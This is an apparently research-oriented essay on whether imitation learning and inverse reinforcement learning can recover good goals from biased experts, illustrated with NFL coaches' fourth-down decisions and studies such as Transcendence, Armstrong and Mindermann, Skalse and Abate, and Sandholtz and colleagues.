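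### When a copy outperforms its experts

These bounds limit how much worse a copy can be than the expert, but they leave open whether it can be better. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes imitation as limited to the performance of the demonstrations unless the learner has a reward or some other correcting signal. Agreement among experts can sometimes serve as that signal. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model trained only to imitate can outperform each of its experts if they make different mistakes.

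In this theory, several experts face the same range of situations, and a randomly chosen expert picks the action in each one. The model has unlimited data, so it learns the average of the experts' action probabilities exactly. If it then picks actions with those probabilities, its average reward equals the average of the experts' rewards. The best expert does at least as well as that average, so imitation alone cannot beat the best expert here.

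The result changes when the developer lowers the temperature, a setting τ that controls how often the model takes its most likely actions. The usual rule raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and 0.5 squares them before rescaling. Near zero, the model almost always takes the most likely action, which amounts to a majority vote among the experts. Zhang and colleagues, whose formula is slightly different but has the same limit, proved that a model with a low enough temperature outperforms the best expert if and only if a model that always takes the most likely action does too.

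This condition holds in at least two cases. In one, a single expert makes a fixed share of decisions at random and the best choice in the rest. In the other, each expert chooses perfectly in their own area and randomly elsewhere, and the test includes situations from at least two areas.

Invented numbers can illustrate the case with several experts. Suppose three coaches face three equally common kinds of fourth down, and going for it is always right. Each coach understands a different kind and tosses a coin between punting and going for it on the other two. Each coach is then right on two-thirds of all plays, and the pooled records are right two-thirds of the time on each kind of fourth down. A model trained to match these records does no better than any of the coaches when sampled at a temperature of 1, but it is right 80% of the time at 0.5 and almost always right near zero.

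Zhang and colleagues tested the idea in chess. They trained neural networks on human games from the website Lichess, which recorded about a billion games in the period they used. They trained one network only on games by players rated up to 1000 on the Glicko-2 scale, where higher numbers mean stronger players. For two others, the limits were 1300 and 1500. The networks received the moves and results as text, without the players' ratings or an image of the board. Zhang and colleagues then rated the networks by their results against Stockfish, a chess program, basing each rating on 300 games.

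At a temperature near zero, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating. For the weakest network, Zhang and colleagues found that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, by about 2 percentage points per move on average. Most of this gain came from a few positions. This fits the idea that weaker players often choose sensible moves but occasionally blunder, each in their own way.

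They suspect that the third network failed because its players' choices were less diverse. Random errors may account for the difference between players rated 1000 and 1500, but perhaps not for the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000. Players' moves in common positions were also less varied in the datasets with higher rating limits, which fits this explanation. But three networks are too few to establish it, and varied choices don't guarantee that a majority vote will find the right move. Choices are as varied when 10% of players find the right move as when 10% blunder, but the majority is right only when 10% blunder.

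Averaging can also help when there is only one expert. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) explains that a statistical model of a judge can outperform the judge because it leaves out the judge's inconsistency from one occasion to the next. But the model keeps any bias the judge brings to every decision.

### When experts make the same error

Now suppose the three coaches punt whenever they don't understand the situation, instead of tossing a coin, because a punt is easier to justify. Each coach still understands a different kind of fourth down and correctly goes for it there, so each is right on one-third of all plays. The pooled records show the right choice one-third of the time on every kind of fourth down. At a temperature of 0.5, the model is right only 20% of the time, which is worse than any of the coaches, and near zero it is almost never right.

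The same happens with Romer's counts. On the 1,068 fourth downs where his estimates favoured an attempt, coaches went for it 10.2% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, a model that had learned this rate would go for it with probability

0.102² / (0.102² + 0.898²) = 0.0104 / 0.817 = 1.3%

The table extends this calculation to other temperatures, on the assumption that the model learns a single probability for each of Romer's two groups of fourth downs.

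| Temperature | Goes for it where an attempt is better | Goes for it where a kick is better | Agreement with Romer's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0% | 0% | 60.0% |
| 0.5 | 1.3% | Almost never | 60.5% |
| 1 (the coaches' own rates) | 10.2% | 0.6% | 63.8% |
| 2 | 25.2% | 7.0% | 65.9% |

Lowering the temperature removes the coaches' few bad attempts, but it also removes nearly all the good ones. Raising it to 2 helps slightly, because the policy gains more good attempts than bad ones. At much higher temperatures the policy chooses almost at random, and agreement falls toward 50%. A designer would have to estimate which choices were better before knowing to raise the temperature, and could then use those estimates directly.

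When coaches choose between two options, lowering the policy's temperature makes it choose their more common option even more often, as does the cleaning method that gives more weight to common choices. On fourth and 1, a temperature of 0.5 would make a policy trained on 2014 choices go for it 34% of the time instead of 42%, and one trained on 2024 choices 86% instead of 71%. If going for it is right on most of these plays, the lower temperature makes the 2014 policy worse and the 2024 policy better.

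The data that Brill and colleagues collected from the 2018 to 2022 seasons fall near this tipping point. When their models clearly favoured an attempt, coaches went for it 49% of the time, so a lower temperature would hardly change the policy on average. But the rate varied between situations. A lower temperature would correct the remaining errors where most coaches went for it and make the policy worse where most kicked.

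Adding more coaches to the data doesn't solve the problem. Arbuzov separates each judge's bias into a part that all judges share and a part that varies. If any two judges' varying parts have correlation ρ, the variance of their average across *k* judges is

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*]

where σ² is the variance for one judge. With no correlation, this falls towards zero as *k* grows, but with a positive correlation it can never fall below ρσ². Arbuzov calculates that 12 judges with a correlation of 0.9 reduce this part of the bias only as much as 1.1 independent judges would. The same formula gives 1.1 for all 32 head coaches in the NFL. The part of the bias that all judges share does not shrink at all.

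Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) continued the chess work and described this limitation in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They trained a small language model on text written by simulated experts who knew different parts of a large collection of invented facts. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. But the experts' errors were random and independent, and Abreu and colleagues note that people often share misconceptions, so a majority vote is not always reliable.

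The result also depends on how many wrong answers are available. When a question about an invented fact has many possible wrong answers, 80 mistaken experts may split their votes among so many of them that the 20 correct experts win. On fourth down, a team has only two or three options, and usually only one kind of kick is sensible. Errors therefore concentrate on the same answer, and the right choice needs close to half the votes to win.

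Abreu and colleagues describe two other ways in which a model can outperform its experts. One, which they call skill selection, works when people contribute more data on the subjects they know best, as when lawyers answer most of the questions about law. They show that, with two experts, this requires the one who gets better results in a situation to tend to supply more of the data there. Football records are unlikely to meet this condition. Coaches must decide what to do on every fourth down their team faces, whether or not they understand the odds, so timid coaches contribute roughly as much data as bold ones.

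The other, skill generalisation, combines facts known to different experts to answer a question that none of them could answer alone. In football, a model might learn from one set of plays how often teams gain three yards and from another how much field position is worth, then combine these to assess an attempt that coaches never make. Romer's calculation worked this way. But it used the results of plays and an explicit goal, whereas training a model only to predict coaches' choices does not teach it to use such knowledge to recommend a choice they rejected.

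Simulated decisions about patients provide a closer test of shared bias. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) proposes a method that uses consistency among experts to help choose which decisions to learn from, and is meant to keep individual experts' errors and quirks out of the model. In some simulations, half the experts screened out every woman, whether or not she needed priority. In others, all of them screened out 80% of the women who should have had priority. The method made overall performance worse when experts were consistent because they all shared a bias that made their decisions nearly certain. This result supports the argument about majority votes, although the researchers chose the biases rather than measuring them in real experts.

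### Evidence from coaches' decisions

Brill and colleagues have already built something close to a policy that copies coaches' choices. They fitted a machine learning model to 94,786 fourth-down plays since 1999 to predict whether a typical coach would punt, kick a field goal or go for it. The model uses field position, yards to go, time left, score, the bookmakers' point spread and the era of the game. They built it to show typical behaviour beside their own advice, and did not use it to call plays or measure how many games it would win.

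For the 2023 Patriots play on which Brill and colleagues' own models were almost evenly divided, their model of coaches' choices gave an 85% chance of a field goal and a 15% chance of going for it. A policy that copied coaches by always taking their most likely action would kick every time there. In the model, the point spread also had very little effect on coaches' choices. Brill and colleagues think it should matter, because favourites do better to be more aggressive in some situations, such as late in close games. A policy that copied the coaches would also give the point spread very little weight, whatever their reason for doing so.

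Sandholtz and colleagues also fitted a model to NFL coaches' choices, but they wanted to infer how much risk coaches tolerate. They found that coaches accept more risk in the opponent's half of the field than in their own. A policy that copies the coaches should show the same difference, but the researchers did not test one in play.

No published study appears to have trained a policy on coaches' decisions and measured how often it wins, or to have asked language models for fourth-down calls and scored the answers. The claim that learned policies would inherit coaches' biases therefore rests on reasoning rather than direct evidence. That reasoning is strong in the case of behavioural cloning, since a policy that reproduces the coaches' choices must also reproduce their mistakes. The argument that sampling at low temperatures does harm is more conditional, because it depends on most coaches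 making the same mistake in the same situation.

One direct test would be to train one policy on old seasons and another on recent ones, run both in a simulator at several temperatures, and compare their wins with the coaches' wins. Lowering the temperature should improve both policies if coaches' errors were mostly independent, but should make the older policy lose more games if the errors were mostly shared. The simulator would need reliable success rates for fourth-down attempts that coaches rarely made, so researchers would have to estimate them from third downs or later seasons.

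The result for language models is harder to predict because their training text may include both reports of coaches' decisions and articles by analysts who criticise those decisions. A model might recommend a punt because it learned the coaches' habit, or going for it because it is repeating the analysts' advice. To tell whether a model was doing more than repeating either group, a tester would need fourth downs on which the coaches' custom and the analysts' usual advice were both wrong.

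## What reward inference concludes from blame-avoiding choices

Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to improve on copying an expert's actions, because a learner that has inferred the expert's goal can search for better ways to achieve it. This works only if the inferred goal is right, and when experts act to avoid blame, the learner can infer a goal that is harmful to pursue.

### The wrong sign

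On the 1,068 fourth downs where Romer's estimates favoured going for it, coaches kicked 959 times and went for it 109 times. If a learner using the Boltzmann-rational model treats these fourth downs as one situation, it infers the difference in value from the log odds:

β [Q(kick) − Q(go)] = log(959/109) = 2.17

With β set to 1, the inferred reward for kicking is 2.17 units higher than for going for it. Romer estimated that kicking was worth an average of 0.35 points less on the plays where coaches kicked. A different positive β would change the size of the inferred difference but not its sign.

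More data would make the estimate more precise without correcting it. If the decisions were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 1.98 to 2.37, and ten times as many decisions in the same proportions would narrow it to between 2.11 and 2.24. A system that maximised the inferred reward would kick on all 1,068 fourth downs, including the 109 where coaches had gone for it. It would make more mistakes than the coaches, and the same mistakes as a cloned policy run at a temperature near zero.

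Coaches' choices still responded to the merits of going for it. Where Romer's estimates favoured a kick, coaches kicked 1,595 times and went for it 9 times, which gives kicking an inferred advantage of 5.18 units. Where the estimates favoured going for it, that advantage falls to 2.17 units. Subtracting any constant between these two figures from the value of kicking would rank the better option higher in both groups. But a learner that sees only the choices has no reason to subtract anything, because the choices are equally consistent with coaches believing that kicking is that good.

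### Goals and biases in one record

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner *p*, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, mistakes and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy π, where

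*p*(R) = π

For any policy and any reward whatsoever, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π will do. Several explanations of a coach who punts on a certain fourth down therefore fit the record perfectly:

| What the coach wants | How the coach plans |
|---|---|
| To win | Well, except for overestimating the risk of failure |
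| To win and to keep the job | Well |
| To punt in this situation | By taking whichever action has the highest immediate reward |
| Nothing | By punting here, whatever the reward |
| Not to punt in this situation | By taking whichever action has the lowest immediate reward |
| To lose | By doing what the coach in the first row would do with the opposite goal |

Some other ambiguities in reward inference are milder. For example, doubling every reward is harmless because it leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Others disappear if the observer can watch an optimal expert in enough different environments. Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity may remain even then, because the policy π already specifies what the person would do in every situation.

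When theories fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. A program that produces any of these pairs can produce the policy by running the planner on the reward, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The pairs in the third, fourth and fifth rows of the table come close to that minimum because each needs only a few lines of code on top of the policy. The pair in the last row is about as simple as the one in the first because they differ only by two minus signs.

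They then argue that the explanation people would consider reasonable is more complex than these, because it has to specify how large each bias is and where it applies. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected their willingness to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, so a reasonable explanation includes choices that the policy doesn't settle.

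Other measures of simplicity work no better. Penalising slow programs doesn't rule out the planner that ignores rewards, because it runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex rules out the three simple pairs, but a pair that uses the third row's explanation in some situations and the fourth row's in the rest can still meet the requirement.

The second half of this argument is weaker than the first, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. They show that a reasonable explanation is complex, but the simplest program that produces human behaviour may be complex too, and it might work by combining goals with a planner. The argument also seems to prove too much. A physicist could "explain" the universe with a law that lists every event in order, yet preferring simple theories still works well in physics.

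The comparison with physics doesn't hold for the minus signs. Two minus signs in a physical theory cancel out in every prediction, so nobody needs to remove them. But a designer who infers a coach's goal plans to keep the reward and replace the planner with a better one. If the inferred pair is the one in the last row, this removes the planner's minus sign but keeps the reward's, and the new system optimizes for losing.

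In practice a designer can rule out that pair by assuming that coaches would rather win than lose. *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* acknowledges that the result seems highly theoretical, because people usually find it obvious what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people manage this only because they share normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as sensible behaviour. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions.

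For fourth downs, the common-sense assumptions rule out the absurd rows but leave the first two, which are the explanations that matter here. It is not obvious to people which of the two is right. When colleagues in Rasmusen's survey explained inflated revenue forecasts, they split almost evenly between intention and inexperience.

Knowing how a person reached a decision can help identify their goal when the decision alone does not. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the better hand. These goals are opposites, but knowing whether she based her decision on her cards or on Bob's manner would distinguish them. Play-by-play records contain the coach's call but no comparable information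 about how the coach reached it.

An expert may also have no fixed goal to infer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment (2024)* disputes the assumption that people approximately maximise a utility or reward function, partly because people construct their preferences and hold values they cannot measure on one scale. A coach may never have decided how much win probability a safer job is worth. The inferred λ would then summarise the coach's past choices without describing anything the coach had in mind.

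### When the assumed model is slightly wrong

Designers usually assume that the planner is Boltzmann-rational. This is never exactly true, so they need to know how much a small error matters.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how far an inferred reward function is from the true one, using a distance that runs from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 when two rewards rank all policies in the same order, so optimising one is as good as optimising the other. At 0.5 the rewards are almost unrelated. A behavioural model is robust to a given kind of error if the inferred reward is guaranteed to stay within a chosen distance of the true one despite that error.

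The Boltzmann-rational model provably tolerates a departure only if the demonstrator still acts like a Boltzmann-rational person with a slightly different reward. A career-minded coach may follow the Boltzmann rule for D = T + λC, which adds a weighted career motive C to the intended reward T. The learner then recovers D correctly, but its error in estimating T is the distance between D and T. The inference is harmless if the career motive hardly changes the ranking of policies, but on fourth downs the motive can reverse that ranking.

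A wrong value of β does no damage by this measure, since it only rescales the reward, but a wrong belief about the odds is much more serious. Suppose a learner assumes that coaches expect attempts to succeed half the time. A reward of +*y* for success and −*y* for failure then averages zero, so the learner can't infer *y* from their choices. If the actual success rate is 49%, the same reward changes the value of going for it by −0.02*y*, so a large enough *y*, positive or negative, can make the attempt look arbitrarily bad or good. Skalse and Abate prove that even the smallest error about how actions lead to results means the distance can't be guaranteed to stay below 0.5. The same holds for errors about the rate at which people discount future rewards.

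Another of their theorems covers small changes in the observed behaviour. When β is 50, a coach goes for it slightly more than half the time if going for it is better by 0.0001, and slightly less than half the time if it is worse by 0.0001. The behaviour is almost identical even though the two rewards are opposites. No continuous behavioural model, including the Boltzmann-rational model, can guarantee a good inference in such cases.

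These are worst-case results. The distance ignores the size of the rewards, so it counts a reversed near-tie as a complete failure, even though the wrong choice would barely hurt a football team. Skalse and Abate note that limiting the rewards the learner may consider could avoid some of the problems, as long as the true reward remains among them. For example, a designer who allowed rewards only for winning would rule out a huge hidden *y*.

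Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They show that in any task with a continuous range of actions, a demonstrator can behave almost exactly as the learner assumes and still mislead it badly about the reward. But they consider this unlikely, because their construction changes the demonstrator's probabilities only at the exact actions in the data.

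Their positive result concerns a reward with parameters θ, such as the value of reaching a goal. It measures the gap between the assumed and the actual behaviour by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of action probabilities agree and grows as they separate. Under certain conditions,

average of (inferred θ − true θ)² ≤ (2/*c*) × average divergence

The constant *c* is larger when changes in θ have a clearer effect on the likelihood of people's choices. The main condition, strong log-concavity, roughly means that making an option more rewarding never makes people less likely to choose it. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because the chocolate improves.

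Hong and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds where a demonstrator could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or continue past lava to a goal worth more. Moves went astray 30% of the time. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated that risk, and others overvalued immediate rewards. In both cases, small differences in behaviour led to small errors in the inferred value of the goal.

Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner initially assumed that the players were near-perfect. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the real players and mixed it into the learner's model in growing proportions. The learner's estimate of the landing pad's location improved as the imitation policy's share increased.

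Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measure error by the squared distance between rewards, which can be small even when the two rewards rank policies in opposite orders. They also object to the assumption that only one reward fits the data best, and say that Hong and colleagues leave open whether log-concavity usually holds.

The fourth-down example shows that even where the bound applies, it can allow an error large enough to make the better choice look worse. Coaches with a career motive go for it 27% of the time, while the Boltzmann-rational model with the correct task reward predicts 82%. The divergence between those rates is 0.72. If θ is the advantage of going for it, and the learner considers values from −0.02 to +0.03, then *c* is about 373 and the bound allows a typical error of up to 0.06. The actual error is 0.05, which is within the bound but makes an advantage of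 0.03 look like a disadvantage of 0.02.

Both groups would therefore expect errors here, because the assumed model is far from the coaches' behaviour. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that treating irrational demonstrators as Boltzmann-rational did much more harm than the irrationality itself. In one of their examples, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward without noticing a larger one farther away. A learner that assumes the person saw both concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good. A learner that correctly models the person's limited planning can make far better use of the same behaviour. On fourth downs, a learner given the fact that the career motive lowered the value of an attempt by 0.05 could add that amount back and recover the true advantage.

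The learner can also be wrong about which options the person considered. Skalse and Abate report that Freedman and colleagues showed this kind of error is sometimes catastrophic. On fourth downs in their own half, the coaches in Romer's data went for it only 7 of the 512 times his estimates favoured it. A learner that assumes they weighed both options each time infers an advantage of 4.3 units for kicking. But suppose, as an illustration, that they seriously considered going for it on only ten of those downs. They then chose it seven times out of ten. A habit of punting would explain nearly all the kicks, and the learner would be wrong to infer that the coaches disliked going for it.

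### Rewards that fit the same choices

Even with a correct behavioural model, many rewards usually fit the expert's choices. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, study how a learner should use this set of rewards in a new environment. Some existing methods pick one of the rewards arbitrarily, which works only by luck. Others plan for the worst reward in the set, which can make them too cautious. Lazzati and Metelli prefer to average over the set. They derive a formula for the average reward and show that planning with it produces the policy they want.

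The choice of reward matters because rewards that fit the old data equally well may lead to different decisions when conditions change. Suppose one learner explains the coaches' punts by a penalty of 0.1 for a failed attempt, and another by a penalty of 0.05 for any attempt. When half of attempts succeed, both value going for it at 0.48 and punting at 0.50. If better plays raise the success rate to 60%, the true value of going for it rises to 0.548. The first learner subtracts 0.04, gets 0.508 and goes for it, while the second subtracts 0.05, gets 0.498 and still punts.

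Under the Boltzmann-rational model, every reward that fits the career-minded coaches' choices makes punting better in the original situation, because they punted more often than they went for it. The learner would therefore punt there whether it used the best case, the worst case or the average of these rewards. Averaging cannot help if the true task reward is outside this set. Lazzati and Metelli's method assumes that the learner already knows how the expert's behaviour relates to the reward, but the designer lacks that knowledge.

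### Inferring coaches' attitude to risk

Sandholtz and colleagues applied this kind of inference to real coaches, using NFL play-by-play data from 2014 to 2022. They fixed the rewards at the points teams score, assumed that the coaches' choices were optimal, and inferred how coaches judged uncertain results. A risk-neutral coach compares options by their average value. Sandholtz and colleagues instead modeled coaches as comparing options by a quantile of each option's possible values.

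The quantile at level τ is the value that an option's result stays at or below with probability τ. At τ = 0.5 it is the median. Low values of τ describe cautious coaches. A coach with τ = 0.2, for example, judges each option by a rather bad result, one that the option falls short of only about a fifth of the time.

The possible values come from where the ball may end up next. Sandholtz and colleagues divided fourth downs into 99 states by field position, in groups of ten yards, and by yards to go. For each state and action, they estimated the chance of every possible next situation. The value V of a next situation is any points scored on the play, plus the average number of points by which the team would outscore its opponent from then on. A coach in state *s* is then assumed to choose

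*a*\*(τ) = the action with the highest τ-quantile of V(*s*, *a*)

The quantile was applied only to the next situation because applying it to the whole game would assume the coach is equally cautious on every later play.

Teams rarely went for it, which caused the same difficulty as in Romer's study. Some game states had so few attempts that the raw estimates favored going for it in isolated patches of the field for no apparent reason. Sandholtz and colleagues added third-down plays to the data and smoothed the values so that they fell steadily as teams had farther to go.

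To fit τ, they counted how often the coaches' action differed from the model's:

loss(τ) = (1/N) × number of decisions where *a* ≠ *a*\*(τ)

The best τ is the one with the lowest loss. Often a whole range of values ties, because a small change in τ may not change any recommendation, and the reported estimate is then the middle of the range. The uncertainty estimates come from repeating the entire analysis on 200 bootstrap samples of whole games. The search was limited to values of τ between 0.2 and 0.8 because the recommendations hardly change beyond those levels, and a coach who already punts every time can't show a stronger preference for punting.

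The model also allows τ to differ between regions of the field, but only two regions are workable. With three, one could group the states by whether coaches usually punt, kick a field goal or go for it, then choose a τ for each group that predicts the most common action in every state. No set of regions can achieve a lower loss, so adding more improves nothing, and many different divisions fit equally well. This is a practical version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because fitting a model flexible enough to reproduce any behaviour reveals nothing about the behaviour's cause.

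Sandholtz and colleagues tried 344 plausible ways to divide the field in two. Splitting it at the 40-yard line or at midfield gave almost the same loss, about 0.15, and they chose midfield because it is easier to interpret. Two numbers, one for each half of the field, reproduce about 85% of the coaches' decisions.

### What the fitted quantiles show

Coaches' choices generally fit low quantiles. Sandholtz and colleagues fitted the same model to the recommendations of Ben Baldwin's win-probability model, which they call the 4th Down Bot. In nearly every range of win probability and in both halves of the field, the coaches' quantile, τ, was lower than the bot's. The gap was largest in a team's own half when the team was likely to lose. The gap may be somewhat overstated, because the bot's advice relies on rounded yardage and on attempts that coaches chose because they looked promising.

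When coaches had less than a 5% chance of winning, the gap between their risk tolerance and the bot's nearly disappeared, but only in the opponent's half. Coaches with less than a 20% chance were also much bolder in the fourth quarter than earlier in the game, even at a similar win probability. When their chances were better, the quarter made almost no difference.

At most win probabilities, coaches tolerated more risk in the opponent's half than in their own, and their tolerance also varied more from coach to coach there. In their own half, almost no coach was as willing to take risks as one who simply maximised average points. Over the nine seasons, τ rose in both halves at every level of win probability, and it rose more in the opponent's half.

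After adjusting for team strength and field position, a 0.1 increase in τ was also associated with about 0.08 more points per fourth down. The association is statistically clear but explains only about 5% of the variation, so a coach's estimated τ is a poor predictor of the points the team will gain.

The bot's results are a reason to interpret these numbers cautiously. Its only objective is to win and it has no job to protect, yet it too appeared more tolerant of risk in the opponent's half. This surprised Sandholtz and colleagues, who suggested selective data and the complexity of the bot's model as possible reasons.

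Part of the contrast that Sandholtz and colleagues found among real coaches may also come from using a quantile to measure risk. Suppose an attempt has only two results, one better and one worse than a kick whose value is certain. A coach who follows the quantile rule goes for it whenever the chance of success is above 1 − τ, no matter how much is at stake. A coach who maximises points also weighs the stakes, so the success rate needed varies with field position. By Romer's estimates, it is about 50% in a team's own half, where an attempt is worthwhile with up to about four yards to go, and about 34% at the opponent's 33, where the limit is almost ten yards. These rates correspond to τ values of 0.50 and 0.66, so a coach who maximises points everywhere would look bolder in the opponent's half.

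### Why the quantile does not reveal the motive

Sandholtz and colleagues conclude that their method can explain coaches' decisions as well as predict them. The claim to explain them goes too far, because anything that makes coaches kick more often lowers the fitted τ, even if it has nothing to do with risk.

In the earlier example, the coach who misjudges the odds and the coach who fears being fired both punt 73% of the time, so for each coach, every τ up to 0.5 fits equally well. A third coach who knows the odds, has complete job security and dislikes gambles could have the same record and would get the same estimate.

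Sandholtz and colleagues acknowledge that a coach's true objective may combine winning, points, social conformity and experience. BYU quotes Sandholtz as saying that reputation and the opinions of owners, managers and fans affect coaches' decisions, and that the model accounts for these through each coach's risk parameter. Because that parameter combines all these influences into one number, it can't be used to separate their effects.

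The patterns across situations are more informative than a single τ, but each has a plausible explanation under all three accounts:

| Pattern | Career motive | Taste for risk | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coaches are bolder when defeat is almost certain | A failed attempt adds little blame to an expected loss | People may gamble more readily to escape a loss | The need to score is too obvious to miss |
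| Coaches are bolder in the opponent's half | Giving up the ball near one's own goal line looks reckless | Coaches dislike the larger immediate danger | Coaches overestimate the cost of losing field position |
| Coaches have become bolder over time | Owners and fans began to criticise punts | Teams hired coaches who enjoy risk | Coaches learned the odds |

The quantile can still help predict a coach's choices. An opponent preparing for a game needs to know what a coach will do more than why. BYU reported that Nick Sirianni of the Philadelphia Eagles was the sixth most risk-tolerant of 85 coaches, while Andy Reid of the Kansas City Chiefs was near the middle. Those estimates could help a defence decide whether to expect a kick.

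Predictions from a fitted τ would be less reliable after a change in circumstances. A long contract, for example, might raise the τ of a career-minded coach but not that of a coach who had misjudged the odds. A designer who fits τ once and treats it as a permanent trait would predict the same choices from both. Studies of job security use such differences to separate the two causes, and other methods do so by adding assumptions or data.

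## Ways to separate the career motive from the task objective

We cannot tell from a coach's choices alone how much of the coach's objective is winning and how much is keeping the job. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any reward can fit those choices if we assume a suitable planner. A designer who wants to recover the task reward T from coaches who pursue T + λC therefore needs other information. Five methods add such information, and they differ most in what happens when every expert has the same bias.

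| Method | What the designer has to supply | Result when all experts share the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the bias on tasks with a known goal | Tasks where the goal is known and the bias is the same | Can recover the task reward |
| Weight experts by estimated expertise | The name of the expert behind each choice | Learns the bias as if it were skill |
| Limit how far each expert falls short | A reliable upper limit for each expert | Keeps the task reward as one possibility among many |
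| Watch the expert in chosen environments | Control over the environment | Recovers the biased objective |
| Compare choices under different career pressure | A measure of pressure with a true zero | Can remove the career motive, but not a shared mistake |

### Learning the bias where the goal is known

A designer may know what people want in some tasks but not in others. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tries to learn a person's bias from tasks with known rewards and then account for it in the rest.

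They used a neural network that takes a map of the environment and a reward as inputs and gives the probability of each action. The network repeats an approximate version of dynamic programming, the method Romer used to value field positions. In the first stage of training, the rewards are known, and the learner adjusts the network until its output matches the person's choices, so the network learns the person's planning habits. In the second stage, the learner freezes the network and adjusts the reward for each remaining task until the output matches the person's choices in that task.

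One variant does not need known rewards. It assumes the person is close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

Shah and colleagues tested both versions on 12 simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids. One person planned perfectly, five had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and six were noisy versions of these. For the first version, the data contained 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards and 1,000 without. They scored each version by how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred reward.

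On average, a network trained to treat people as Boltzmann-rational scored 79.7%, and one that learned the bias from known rewards scored 89.5%. The variant scored 86.4% when it started from optimal planning, but only 2.6% when it didn't.

However, the network's approximate planning lowered its score. For the person who planned perfectly, an exact planner scored 98.1% and the learned one 86.9%. On these averages, the loss of 11 percentage points is about equal to the 10-point benefit of learning the bias, although Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss is much larger. Exact planning can also do very badly when its assumption about the person is wrong. It scored 8.7% when it treated a noisy person as perfect.

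The simulated person most like an overcautious coach was the "underconfident" one, who expected moves to go wrong more often than they did. For this person, learning the bias did not beat the better of the two simple assumptions, scoring 86.7% against 88.0% without noise and 91.2% against 91.3% with noise. However, a designer would not know in advance which assumption to choose.

Shah and colleagues recommend a middle course that combines data with what psychologists already know about human biases. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) does this for attention by including a model of attention in the inference.

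Learning a bias from tasks with known rewards works even when all the experts share that bias, because the learner compares their choices with a known goal rather than with each other. In football, a designer could learn the bias from fourth downs where the estimates are reliable and apply it to those where they are weak. This requires the bias to be the same in both groups, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption.

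The weight coaches give to blame varies with the situation. Romer's figures imply a blame weight of 2.8 for fourth and 1 between the opponent's 35- and 40-yard lines, and of 8.6 for fourth and goal on the 1. At the goal line, attempts succeed 62% of the time and coaches kick about half the time. A learner that applied the weight of 2.8 there would infer that a coach who wants only to win should try whenever the chance of success is above 37%. The correct figure is 16%, and a learner that made no correction would infer 62%. The correction based on 2.8 is much too small, but it still leads to the right decision because 62% is well above 37%.

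The tasks with known goals must also put the expert's career at stake. A coach told to win games on a football simulator in private does not risk their career if an attempt fails. A network trained on those games would learn how the coach misjudges the odds, but not how career concerns affect the coach's decisions. Every reward the learner inferred from real games would then include the career motive.

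Coaches also differ from each other. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) objects that corrections of this kind depend only on the situation, so they discount responses that avoided a bias along with those that showed it. If a correction based on insecure coaches were applied to a secure coach who already follows the odds, the learner would overestimate the value of going for it.

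### Weighting coaches by estimated expertise

If some coaches are less biased than others, a learner could give their choices more weight. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, developed a method, ILEED, that estimates expertise from the choices themselves. It needs no rewards or ratings, only a label for who made each choice. The method assumes that demonstrator *i* chooses among *n* actions with probability

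P(a | s, i) = ρᵢ(s) π\*(a | s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s)) / *n*

Here π\* is the optimal policy, which the learner is meant to recover, and ρᵢ(s) is demonstrator *i*'s expertise in situation *s*. A demonstrator with expertise 1 follows π\*, and one with expertise 0 picks actions at random. The learner represents each situation by the skills it requires and each demonstrator by the skills they have, and a closer match means higher expertise. Training finds the policy, skills and expertise levels that make the recorded choices most likely.

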